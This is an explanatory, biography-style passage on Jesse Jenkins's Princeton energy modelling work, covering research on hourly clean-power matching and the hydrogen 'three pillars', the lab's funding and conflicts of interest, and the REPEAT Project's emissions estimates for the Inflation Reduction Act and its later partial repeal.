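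The lab found that the second outcome is usual in the western United States. In *System-level Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-free Electricity Procurement* (2021), Xu, Manocha and colleagues used GenX for what they described as the first analysis of how hourly matching affects a whole grid. With hourly matching, a company buys carbon-free power produced on its own grid during the same hours it uses electricity. Xu, Ricks and colleagues extended the work in *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, a September 2023 working paper, and the journal *Joule* published a revised version in January 2024. They modeled commercial and industrial customers in California and the Mountain West who bought power only from new, local sources.

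Annual matching had almost no long-run effect on emissions. The contracted plants were new, but independent developers built fewer similar plants in response, so fossil fuel plants ran about as much as before. Hourly matching reduced emissions significantly because buyers had to find clean power for the hours when the grid would otherwise have burned fuel. It also led them to buy firm power and long-duration storage that no one else would have bought. The extra cost could exceed $20 per MWh, though a wider choice of technologies reduced it.

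The result for annual matching depends on a surplus of renewable energy certificates, which record that a plant has generated a unit of renewable power. Many states require utilities to hold a certain number. If plants already produce more certificates than the law requires, another buyer pays almost nothing for them and gives developers no reason to build. At a webinar recorded in ESIG's *System-Level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement Strategies* (2023), a participant asked whether the researchers had tested this surplus, and they said they had not done so in depth. But qualifying supply in their main case equaled 43 percent of western electricity demand, while state laws required about 34 percent, so only a large change would close the gap. The ranking also reversed when Xu and colleagues added a binding clean electricity standard for the whole system. Annual matching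 then became the cheapest way to cut emissions further, although the cuts were modest.

Google and Microsoft had committed to hourly matching. Amazon, Meta, Salesforce and General Motors preferred emissions matching, which compares the carbon dioxide a company's consumption causes with the amount its purchases avoid. A company can then buy clean power wherever the local grid is dirtiest, which is often cheaper than covering every hour with local power. These emissions are usually measured by how existing plants respond to a small change in demand at a given moment, which leaves out plants that open or close later as a result. Xu and colleagues found that emissions matching, like annual matching, did almost nothing in the long run. To make the three strategies comparable, they required all purchases to be local, so they did not test the main advantage supporters claim for emissions matching.

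Other modelers have found a similar advantage for hourly matching. Riepin and Brown (2024) concluded in *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement* that it reduces emissions in a range of locations, although Google funded Riepin's work and the two thanked Jenkins for discussions. EPRI, a utility research institute, reported in *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement* that annual matching reduced emissions, but less than hourly matching did. The EPA (2025), however, cautioned that such models have important limitations as a guide to what voluntary purchases achieve.

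### Hydrogen and the three pillars

The same question soon affected a large federal subsidy. The Inflation Reduction Act offered up to $3 for each kilogram of hydrogen produced with emissions of no more than 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide. An electrolyzer, which splits water with electricity, uses about 50 kilowatt-hours to make a kilogram of hydrogen. If gas plants supply that electricity, they emit about 20 kilograms of carbon dioxide, twice as much as making the hydrogen from natural gas in the usual way. The Treasury Department had to decide when a producer drawing power from the grid could count that power as clean.

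In *Minimizing emissions from grid-based hydrogen production in the United States* (2022), Ricks, Xu and Jenkins used GenX to model the western grid in 2030 in six zones. They placed a one-gigawatt electrolyzer in each zone in turn and compared total emissions with and without it. They then divided the difference by the hydrogen produced to find the emissions caused by each kilogram.

The subsidy caused much of the problem. Making a kilogram of hydrogen takes 50 kilowatt-hours, so a $3 credit makes it worth paying up to $60 per MWh for electricity, even before the producer sells any hydrogen. Electrolyzers therefore kept running when coal and gas plants were supplying the extra power. Without purchasing rules, emissions exceeded 10 kilograms per kilogram of hydrogen in every zone and approached 40 in Wyoming and Colorado. Annual matching produced almost the same result. When the researchers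 removed the credit and assumed a sale price of $1, producers ran only when power was cheap and clean, and emissions were very low.

Their solution became known as the three pillars:

- **New supply:** the clean power comes from plants that would not otherwise be running.
- **Deliverability:** the grid can carry the power to the electrolyzer.
- **Hourly matching:** the plants generate the power in the hour when the electrolyzer uses it.

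Dropping any one requirement could undo the benefit. Hourly matching with existing plants achieved nothing, because those plants would have run anyway. When electrolyzers in Wyoming and Colorado relied on solar power from Northern California, congested lines kept some of that power from reaching them, and local fossil fuel plants made up the difference.

Even all three did not guarantee zero emissions. Hydrogen producers sometimes took the best wind sites, and coal plants then stayed open to supply the rest of the grid in place of new wind farms on worse sites. Ricks and colleagues suggested that Congress could address the cause by subsidizing the purchase of electrolyzers instead of each kilogram of hydrogen, since producers would have less reason to run on expensive fossil power.

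Hydrogen companies such as Plug Power argued that strict rules would raise costs and hold back a young industry. Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, wanted its existing reactors to count. Electrolyzers are expensive, so each idle hour raises the cost of the hydrogen they make. In the model, hourly matching reduced their operation in Northern California from 97 to 71 percent of capacity, but it stayed above 90 percent in the other five zones. The rule raised production costs by up to $1 a kilogram, and by almost nothing where geothermal power was available. These figures depend on developers being able to build and connect new plants as modeled, which might be difficult for the first projects.

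Researchers also disagreed. According to the review in *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025), Giovanniello and colleagues found that emissions under annual matching vary greatly with how a model treats new supply. Hourly matching kept emissions below those of conventional hydrogen in all their cases, so the dispute is mainly about whether annual matching could be good enough.

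In December 2023, the Treasury proposed a rule with all three pillars. Jenkins welcomed it as "on the right track" in an essay for Canary Media. The final rule, issued in January 2025, kept the pillars but allowed annual matching through 2029, two years longer than the proposal. It also made exceptions for some nuclear plants at risk of closing and for states with strict emissions limits. In July 2025, Congress left the pillars unchanged but required projects to begin construction before 2028, instead of before 2033, to qualify for the credit. Because producers can claim the credit for ten years, plants that meet the deadline will still have to match hourly from 2030.

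### Who pays for the research

In his 2024 curriculum vitae, Jenkins put his research funding at Princeton at $7.15 million, although the individual awards he listed add up to about $7.5 million. The largest sources, leaving out grants that several funders shared, were:

| Source | Total listed, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|
| US Department of Energy | $2.31 million |
| BP, through Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative | $1 million |
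| Hewlett Foundation | $785,000 |
| Google | $617,000 |
| Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation | $500,000 |
| Sonoma Clean Power, a California electricity supplier | $327,000 |
| GE and GE Vernova | $300,000 |
| Breakthrough Energy, founded by Bill Gates | $300,000 |

Some funders had a direct interest in the results. Google gave the lab three grants, worth about $217,000, to study hourly matching, the approach Google itself had chosen. BP and ExxonMobil helped fund Net-Zero America, and four of its five pathways rely on underground carbon storage, a business both companies have pursued. PSEG, which operates New Jersey's nuclear plants, supported a lab report on the state's electricity that covered the future of those plants, according to the Andlinger Center's *2020/2021 Annual Report*. About $644,000 of the lab's grants came through Fervo Energy, a geothermal company whose technology the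 lab was studying.

Jenkins also works outside the university. He has been a partner in the consulting firm DeSolve since 2018. The firm serves both nonprofit and commercial clients, according to Eavor, a geothermal company that appointed him to its advisory board in 2021. In 2022 he joined the board of Rondo Energy, which stores renewable electricity as heat for factories, and in 2023 he joined the board of Dig Energy. He advises two climate investors, Energy Impact Partners and MUUS Climate Partners. Until 2023 he was also a consultant to the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group.

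The hydrogen paper disclosed gifts from Google, GE and the ClearPath Foundation, Jenkins's share in DeSolve, his work for the Clean Air Task Force and the two investors, and his equity in Eavor. The Eavor stake is relevant because hourly matching increases demand for firm sources such as geothermal power. The paper did not mention Rondo, whose heat storage could compete with hydrogen in industry. However, he may have joined Rondo's board after the manuscript was finished in December 2022. These ties do not show that the findings are wrong. The lab published its input data and results for the hydrogen study, so critics can change the assumptions and run GenX themselves.

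## The REPEAT Project, federal climate law and public roles, 2021 to 2026

In October 2021, Jenkins and his partners began using the methods of Net-Zero America to estimate how much bills then before Congress would each reduce emissions. They called the project the Rapid Energy Policy Evaluation and Analysis Toolkit, or REPEAT. The ZERO Lab leads it with Evolved Energy Research, Erin Mayfield of Dartmouth College and Neha Patankar of Binghamton University, according to REPEAT Project's *A New Toolkit for Evaluating Energy and Climate Policy*. Two small consulting firms, Carbon Impact Consulting and Montara Mountain Energy, helped with data on power lines and sites for wind and solar farms. The Hewlett Foundation's *Princeton University For The REPEAT Project* (2022) records one grant of $255,000 for the work, over 26 months.

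### From a bill to an emissions estimate

The team starts with the text of the bill. In *REPEAT Project Section-by-Section Summary*, Jenkins, Farbes and colleagues (2022) listed how they would treat each provision and how it changed from one version to the next. They warned users that the summaries might contain errors.

The team modeled tax credits as lower prices. The Inflation Reduction Act offered buyers of electric cars up to $7,500, but only if the cars met rules on where their batteries and minerals came from. The team expected manufacturers to need time to comply, so it assumed an average credit of $5,000 for 2025 and 2026, $6,000 for 2027 and 2028, and the full $7,500 from 2029.

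The team models rebates and grants as fixed budgets. It first deducts 20 percent for administration and for purchases that people would have made anyway, then applies the rest to the extra cost of cleaner equipment. For example, a program might have $1 billion for heat pumps that each cost $4,000 more than an ordinary heating system (both figures are invented). After the deduction, $800 million remains, enough for 200,000 heat pumps. When the money runs out, the team holds heat pumps' share of sales at the level it has reached.

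The team runs these inputs through EnergyPATHWAYS and RIO, the two models used for Net-Zero America, and adds outside estimates for what neither model can represent, such as carbon stored in forests and soils. It also runs the models without the bill and takes the difference between the two results as the bill's estimated effect.

RIO assumes that people and companies do whatever makes economic sense, with few delays in getting permits, equipment or workers. In *The Climate and Energy Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022*, Jenkins, Mayfield and colleagues (2022) therefore told readers to treat the results as a measure of the financial incentives a law creates. They could not model many of the things that would determine whether people responded as RIO assumed. Journalists and politicians usually quoted the results as forecasts.

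### From Build Back Better to the Inflation Reduction Act

REPEAT's first report, on October 20, 2021, covered an infrastructure bill and the Build Back Better Act, President Biden's much larger package of social and climate spending. Democrats soon dropped a program that would have paid utilities to add clean power and charged those that fell behind. According to the REPEAT Project, it published new results without the program on November 12. The infrastructure bill became law that month, and four days later the House passed Build Back Better. That bill stalled in the Senate, where Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused to support it.

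Senate Democrats released a smaller bill, the Inflation Reduction Act, on July 27, 2022. Jenkins and colleagues published their analysis eight days later. The Senate passed the bill on August 7 and the House on August 12, and Biden signed it on August 16.

The analysis put US emissions in 2030 at 42 percent below their 2005 level with the bill and 27 percent below without it. Build Back Better would have reached 46 percent. The new bill would cut emissions by about one billion tons a year, two thirds of what the country still needed to meet its goal of a 50 percent cut. Electricity accounted for about 360 million tons of that reduction, transportation for 280 million, and industry, including carbon capture, for 130 million.

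The team also estimated that Americans would spend nearly $50 billion, or 4 percent, less on energy in 2030. It acknowledged in its report that part of this saving came from the tax credits moving costs from energy bills to taxpayers.

Some of the results followed directly from the assumptions. Jenkins and colleagues wrote that the country could be capturing and storing 200 million tons of carbon dioxide a year by 2030, the most they had allowed the model to store. They also disclosed that they had misapplied the bill's credit for existing nuclear plants, so the model closed about 11 GW of reactors that the credit should have kept open. The error slightly understated the bill's emissions cuts, by 30 to 50 million tons.

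### How other groups' estimates compared

Rhodium Group, a research firm, used a modified version of the federal government's energy model. In *A Turning Point for US Climate Progress* (2022), it estimated that emissions in 2030 would be 32 to 42 percent below the 2005 level with the law and 24 to 35 percent below without it. REPEAT's estimate was at the optimistic end of Rhodium's range.

In 2023 the journal *Science* published a comparison of nine models of the law, led by John Bistline of EPRI, the utility research institute. The models projected 2030 emissions 33 to 40 percent below the 2005 level with the law and 25 to 31 percent below without it. All nine showed a substantial effect, but REPEAT's original estimate of 42 percent was above the top of the range.

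The comparison was not a fully independent check on Jenkins's work, because REPEAT was one of the nine models and he co-wrote the paper. The groups also used each other's estimates. For its August 2022 report, REPEAT took its estimates for forests and farmland from Energy Innovation, another research group that modeled the law, and its figures for industrial carbon capture from Rhodium.

### The warning about power lines

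Five weeks after Biden signed the law, Jenkins, Farbes and colleagues (2022) published a much less encouraging result in *Electricity Transmission is Key to Unlock the Full Potential*. New wind and solar farms need power lines, and the original estimate had assumed that the high-voltage grid would grow by about 2.3 percent a year. It had grown by only about 1 percent a year over the previous decade. The team reran the model with grid growth capped at lower rates.

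| Grid growth per year | Emissions in 2030, compared with 2005 | Share of the law's cuts lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (no added limit) | 42% lower | None |
| 1.5% | 39% lower | About 25% |
| 1% | 30% lower | Over 80% |

The loss was so large because the law also increased demand for electricity. It subsidized electric cars and heat pumps, which would need more power whether or not new wind and solar farms could connect to the grid. In the slowest case, coal and gas plants supplied much of that power, and the country burned over 110 million tons more coal in 2030 than it would have without the law.

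Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, cited the finding the same day and called for faster construction of power lines in *Rep. Peters Warns U.S. Climate Goals at Risk* (2022). The 80 percent figure became a standard argument for permitting reform, or changes to the rules for approving large projects. But the model only limited how fast the grid could grow and did not identify the cause of the delay. Jenkins and colleagues listed planning, siting, permitting and the division of costs as possible obstacles. Some progressives who opposed a permitting deal argued that federal environmental review was only a small part of the problem.

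The team's later work weakened the figure. In *Climate Progress and the 117th Congress*, Jenkins, Mayfield and colleagues (July 2023) estimated that holding grid growth to 1 percent a year would leave emissions 33 to 34 percent below the 2005 level in 2030, compared with 38 to 41 percent if the grid could grow faster. Utility Dive reported this as a loss of about half the possible cuts. Ferrey (2026) still quotes the older figure near the start of a law review article and describes it as a change in Jenkins's assessment after the law passed. In the August 2022 report, the team had already named transmission as something that could slow construction, but had not estimated the effect.

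### Influence in Congress

Jenkins and colleagues wrote in 2023 that REPEAT had "played a central role" in informing debate and media coverage of the legislation. They linked to a *Wall Street Journal* profile of Jenkins from that year, and its web address refers to him as the professor "helping guide billions in climate spending." Ferrey also connects Jenkins's analysis with the senators who passed the law.

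The August 2022 report came out after Senate leaders had released the bill's text and three days before the vote, so it was better suited to defending the bill than to shaping it. It let supporters summarize a long, complicated law as cutting emissions by a billion tons a year and closing two thirds of the remaining gap. The earlier reports had a better chance of affecting the contents, because the team modeled several versions of Build Back Better while Democrats were still deciding what to keep. Even so, published estimates were only one of many pressures on the negotiators, and Manchin's objections had more to do with inflation and energy security than with emissions.

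Groups outside Congress also used REPEAT's numbers. Climate Central (2022), which supplies climate information to journalists, reported REPEAT's estimate that the law could reduce air pollution enough to prevent 63,000 premature deaths by 2035. The July 2023 report lowered that estimate to between 17,000 and 37,000 for the climate and infrastructure laws together.

### Projections and outcomes

The August 2022 report gave a single emissions estimate, with a margin of only 20 million tons for uncertainty about oil and gas production. In 2023 the team replaced it with three cases. The deduction from rebate budgets, for example, became 40 percent in the conservative case, 20 percent in the middle one and 10 percent in the optimistic one. The projected electric share of new cars in 2030 ranged from 42 to 65 percent. All three cases used the same assumptions about economic growth and fuel prices,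 so the published range still understated the uncertainty.

Jenkins, Farbes and Jones (2024), in *Climate Progress 2024*, checked the model's results for 2023 against what had happened and lowered their estimates again.

| Date of report | Emissions in 2030 under January 2021 policies, compared with 2005 | With later policies | Annual cut from later policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 26% lower | 42% lower | About 1 billion tons |
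| July 2023 | 28 to 29% lower | 37 to 41% lower | 520 to 780 million tons |
| August 2024 | 25% lower | 32 to 34% lower | 500 to 600 million tons |

At least half of the decline between 2023 and 2024 had little to do with the laws. The team now expected a larger economy that used more energy, which raised projected emissions with or without the laws. It also raised its estimates of construction and borrowing costs and assumed tighter limits on how fast developers could build. The 2024 figures would have been worse without new federal rules on power plants, vehicles and methane, which the earlier reports had left out.

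Wind power fell furthest behind the projections. The 2023 report projected that developers would add an average of 39 to 43 GW of onshore wind a year through 2030, while federal forecasters expected about 7 GW a year in 2023 and 2024. Solar was much closer, with 44 to 51 GW a year in the model compared with an expected 41 GW. Jenkins and colleagues had warned about this kind of error in 2022. The tax credits made wind farms profitable on paper, but a wind farm usually also needs a windy site, local consent and a new power line.

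By 2024 the team had also stopped modeling a path that met the national goal for 2030. Its net-zero benchmark followed a straight line from current emissions to zero in 2050, which put emissions only 46 percent below the 2005 level by 2030.

### Estimating the repeal

After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, REPEAT began estimating the effects of undoing the policies it had analyzed. An early report covered electric cars, and the next, REPEAT Project's *A Fork In The Road* (2025), published in May, covered both the laws and the Biden administration's regulations. Repealing them would add about 500 million tons to annual emissions in 2030 and more than a billion tons in 2035, according to a summary in *REPEAT (Rapid Energy Policy Evaluation and Toolkit) on US energy policy changes*. The 2024 update had credited the same policies with total cuts close to these figures,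 so the model projected that repeal would undo nearly all of those cuts. Evolved Energy Research (2025) wrote that the bill the House had just passed was effectively the report's full repeal case.

The Senate softened parts of that bill, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, and Trump signed the final version on July 4, 2025. The law ended the credits for electric cars that September. To qualify for the main tax credits, new wind and solar projects had to begin construction by July 4, 2026, or start operating by the end of 2027.

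*Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill on the US Energy Transition* (Jenkins, Farbes and Haley, 2025) estimated that the final bill would add 190 million tons to annual emissions in 2030 and 470 million in 2035, and raise Americans' energy spending by over $50 billion in 2035. These July figures are not directly comparable with the much larger ones from May. They covered only what the bill added after the administration had used its executive powers to weaken climate policy, while the May figures included the loss of the regulations.

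A later analysis by MIT CEEPR (2026), an energy policy center at MIT, was more optimistic about the country's long-term direction. The center concluded that the repeal slows the move to clean energy without reversing it because, it reasoned, permits, sites and grid connections limit how fast developers can build clean power with or without subsidies, which limits the damage from removing them. In a related argument, the researcher Bermel told Heatmap, a climate news outlet, that the law had made clean energy cheaper and thereby exposed how badly permitting and supply problems were holding it back. An analyst at Rhodium told Heatmap that Bermel's findings were reasonably consistent with his group's view.

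These arguments are compatible with REPEAT's figures, since a slower transition also means higher emissions in 2035. But they suggest that the size of the increase depends on how quickly developers could have built with the subsidies in place, and REPEAT had already overestimated that pace once. As of August 2026, the July 2025 report was the latest listed on REPEAT Project's *Data Driven Energy & Climate Policy Evaluation*.

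### Data centers

The 2024 update relied on a 2023 federal forecast that included only about 40 terawatt-hours (TWh) of growth in data centers' electricity use by 2030. Jenkins and his co-authors cautioned in August 2024 that data centers could need another 50 to 260 TWh by then, and more by 2035. They took this range from projections by Rhodium and Goldman Sachs, but called the growth "highly uncertain" and did not include it in their results.

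In the update's middle case, US electricity use grew by about 700 TWh between 2021 and 2030. The missing demand could have increased that growth by 7 to 37 percent. If gas plants supplied all of it at 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, emissions would rise by 20 to 104 million tons a year. At the high end, that would cancel about a fifth of the reduction of 500 to 600 million tons that the team credited to federal policy.

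### Committees, honors and *Shift Key*

Jenkins also served on the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine's committee on accelerating the decarbonization of the US energy system, according to his Mother Jones author page. The National Academies provide expert advice to the government.

As REPEAT's figures spread, Jenkins began to appear regularly in the national media. He was a guest on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a *New York Times* podcast, first in September 2022 and again in 2025. His curriculum vitae links to 2023 honors from Vox and the construction magazine *Engineering News-Record*. *TIME* included him in its lists of influential people in 2024.

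In February 2024 he and Robinson Meyer, Heatmap's founding executive editor, started *Shift Key*, a weekly podcast about climate change and the move away from fossil fuels. Jenkins discussed his own research on the podcast, including the May 2025 repeal estimates soon after he published them.

He later left the podcast. A podcast directory's entry, last updated with an episode from March 2026, still lists it as Heatmap's *Shift Key with Robinson Meyer and Jesse Jenkins* (2026). By October 2026 Meyer was hosting alone, and the title on the podcast's own page is now *Shift Key with Robinson Meyer*. Heatmap's notes for the autumn episodes give no reason for the change.
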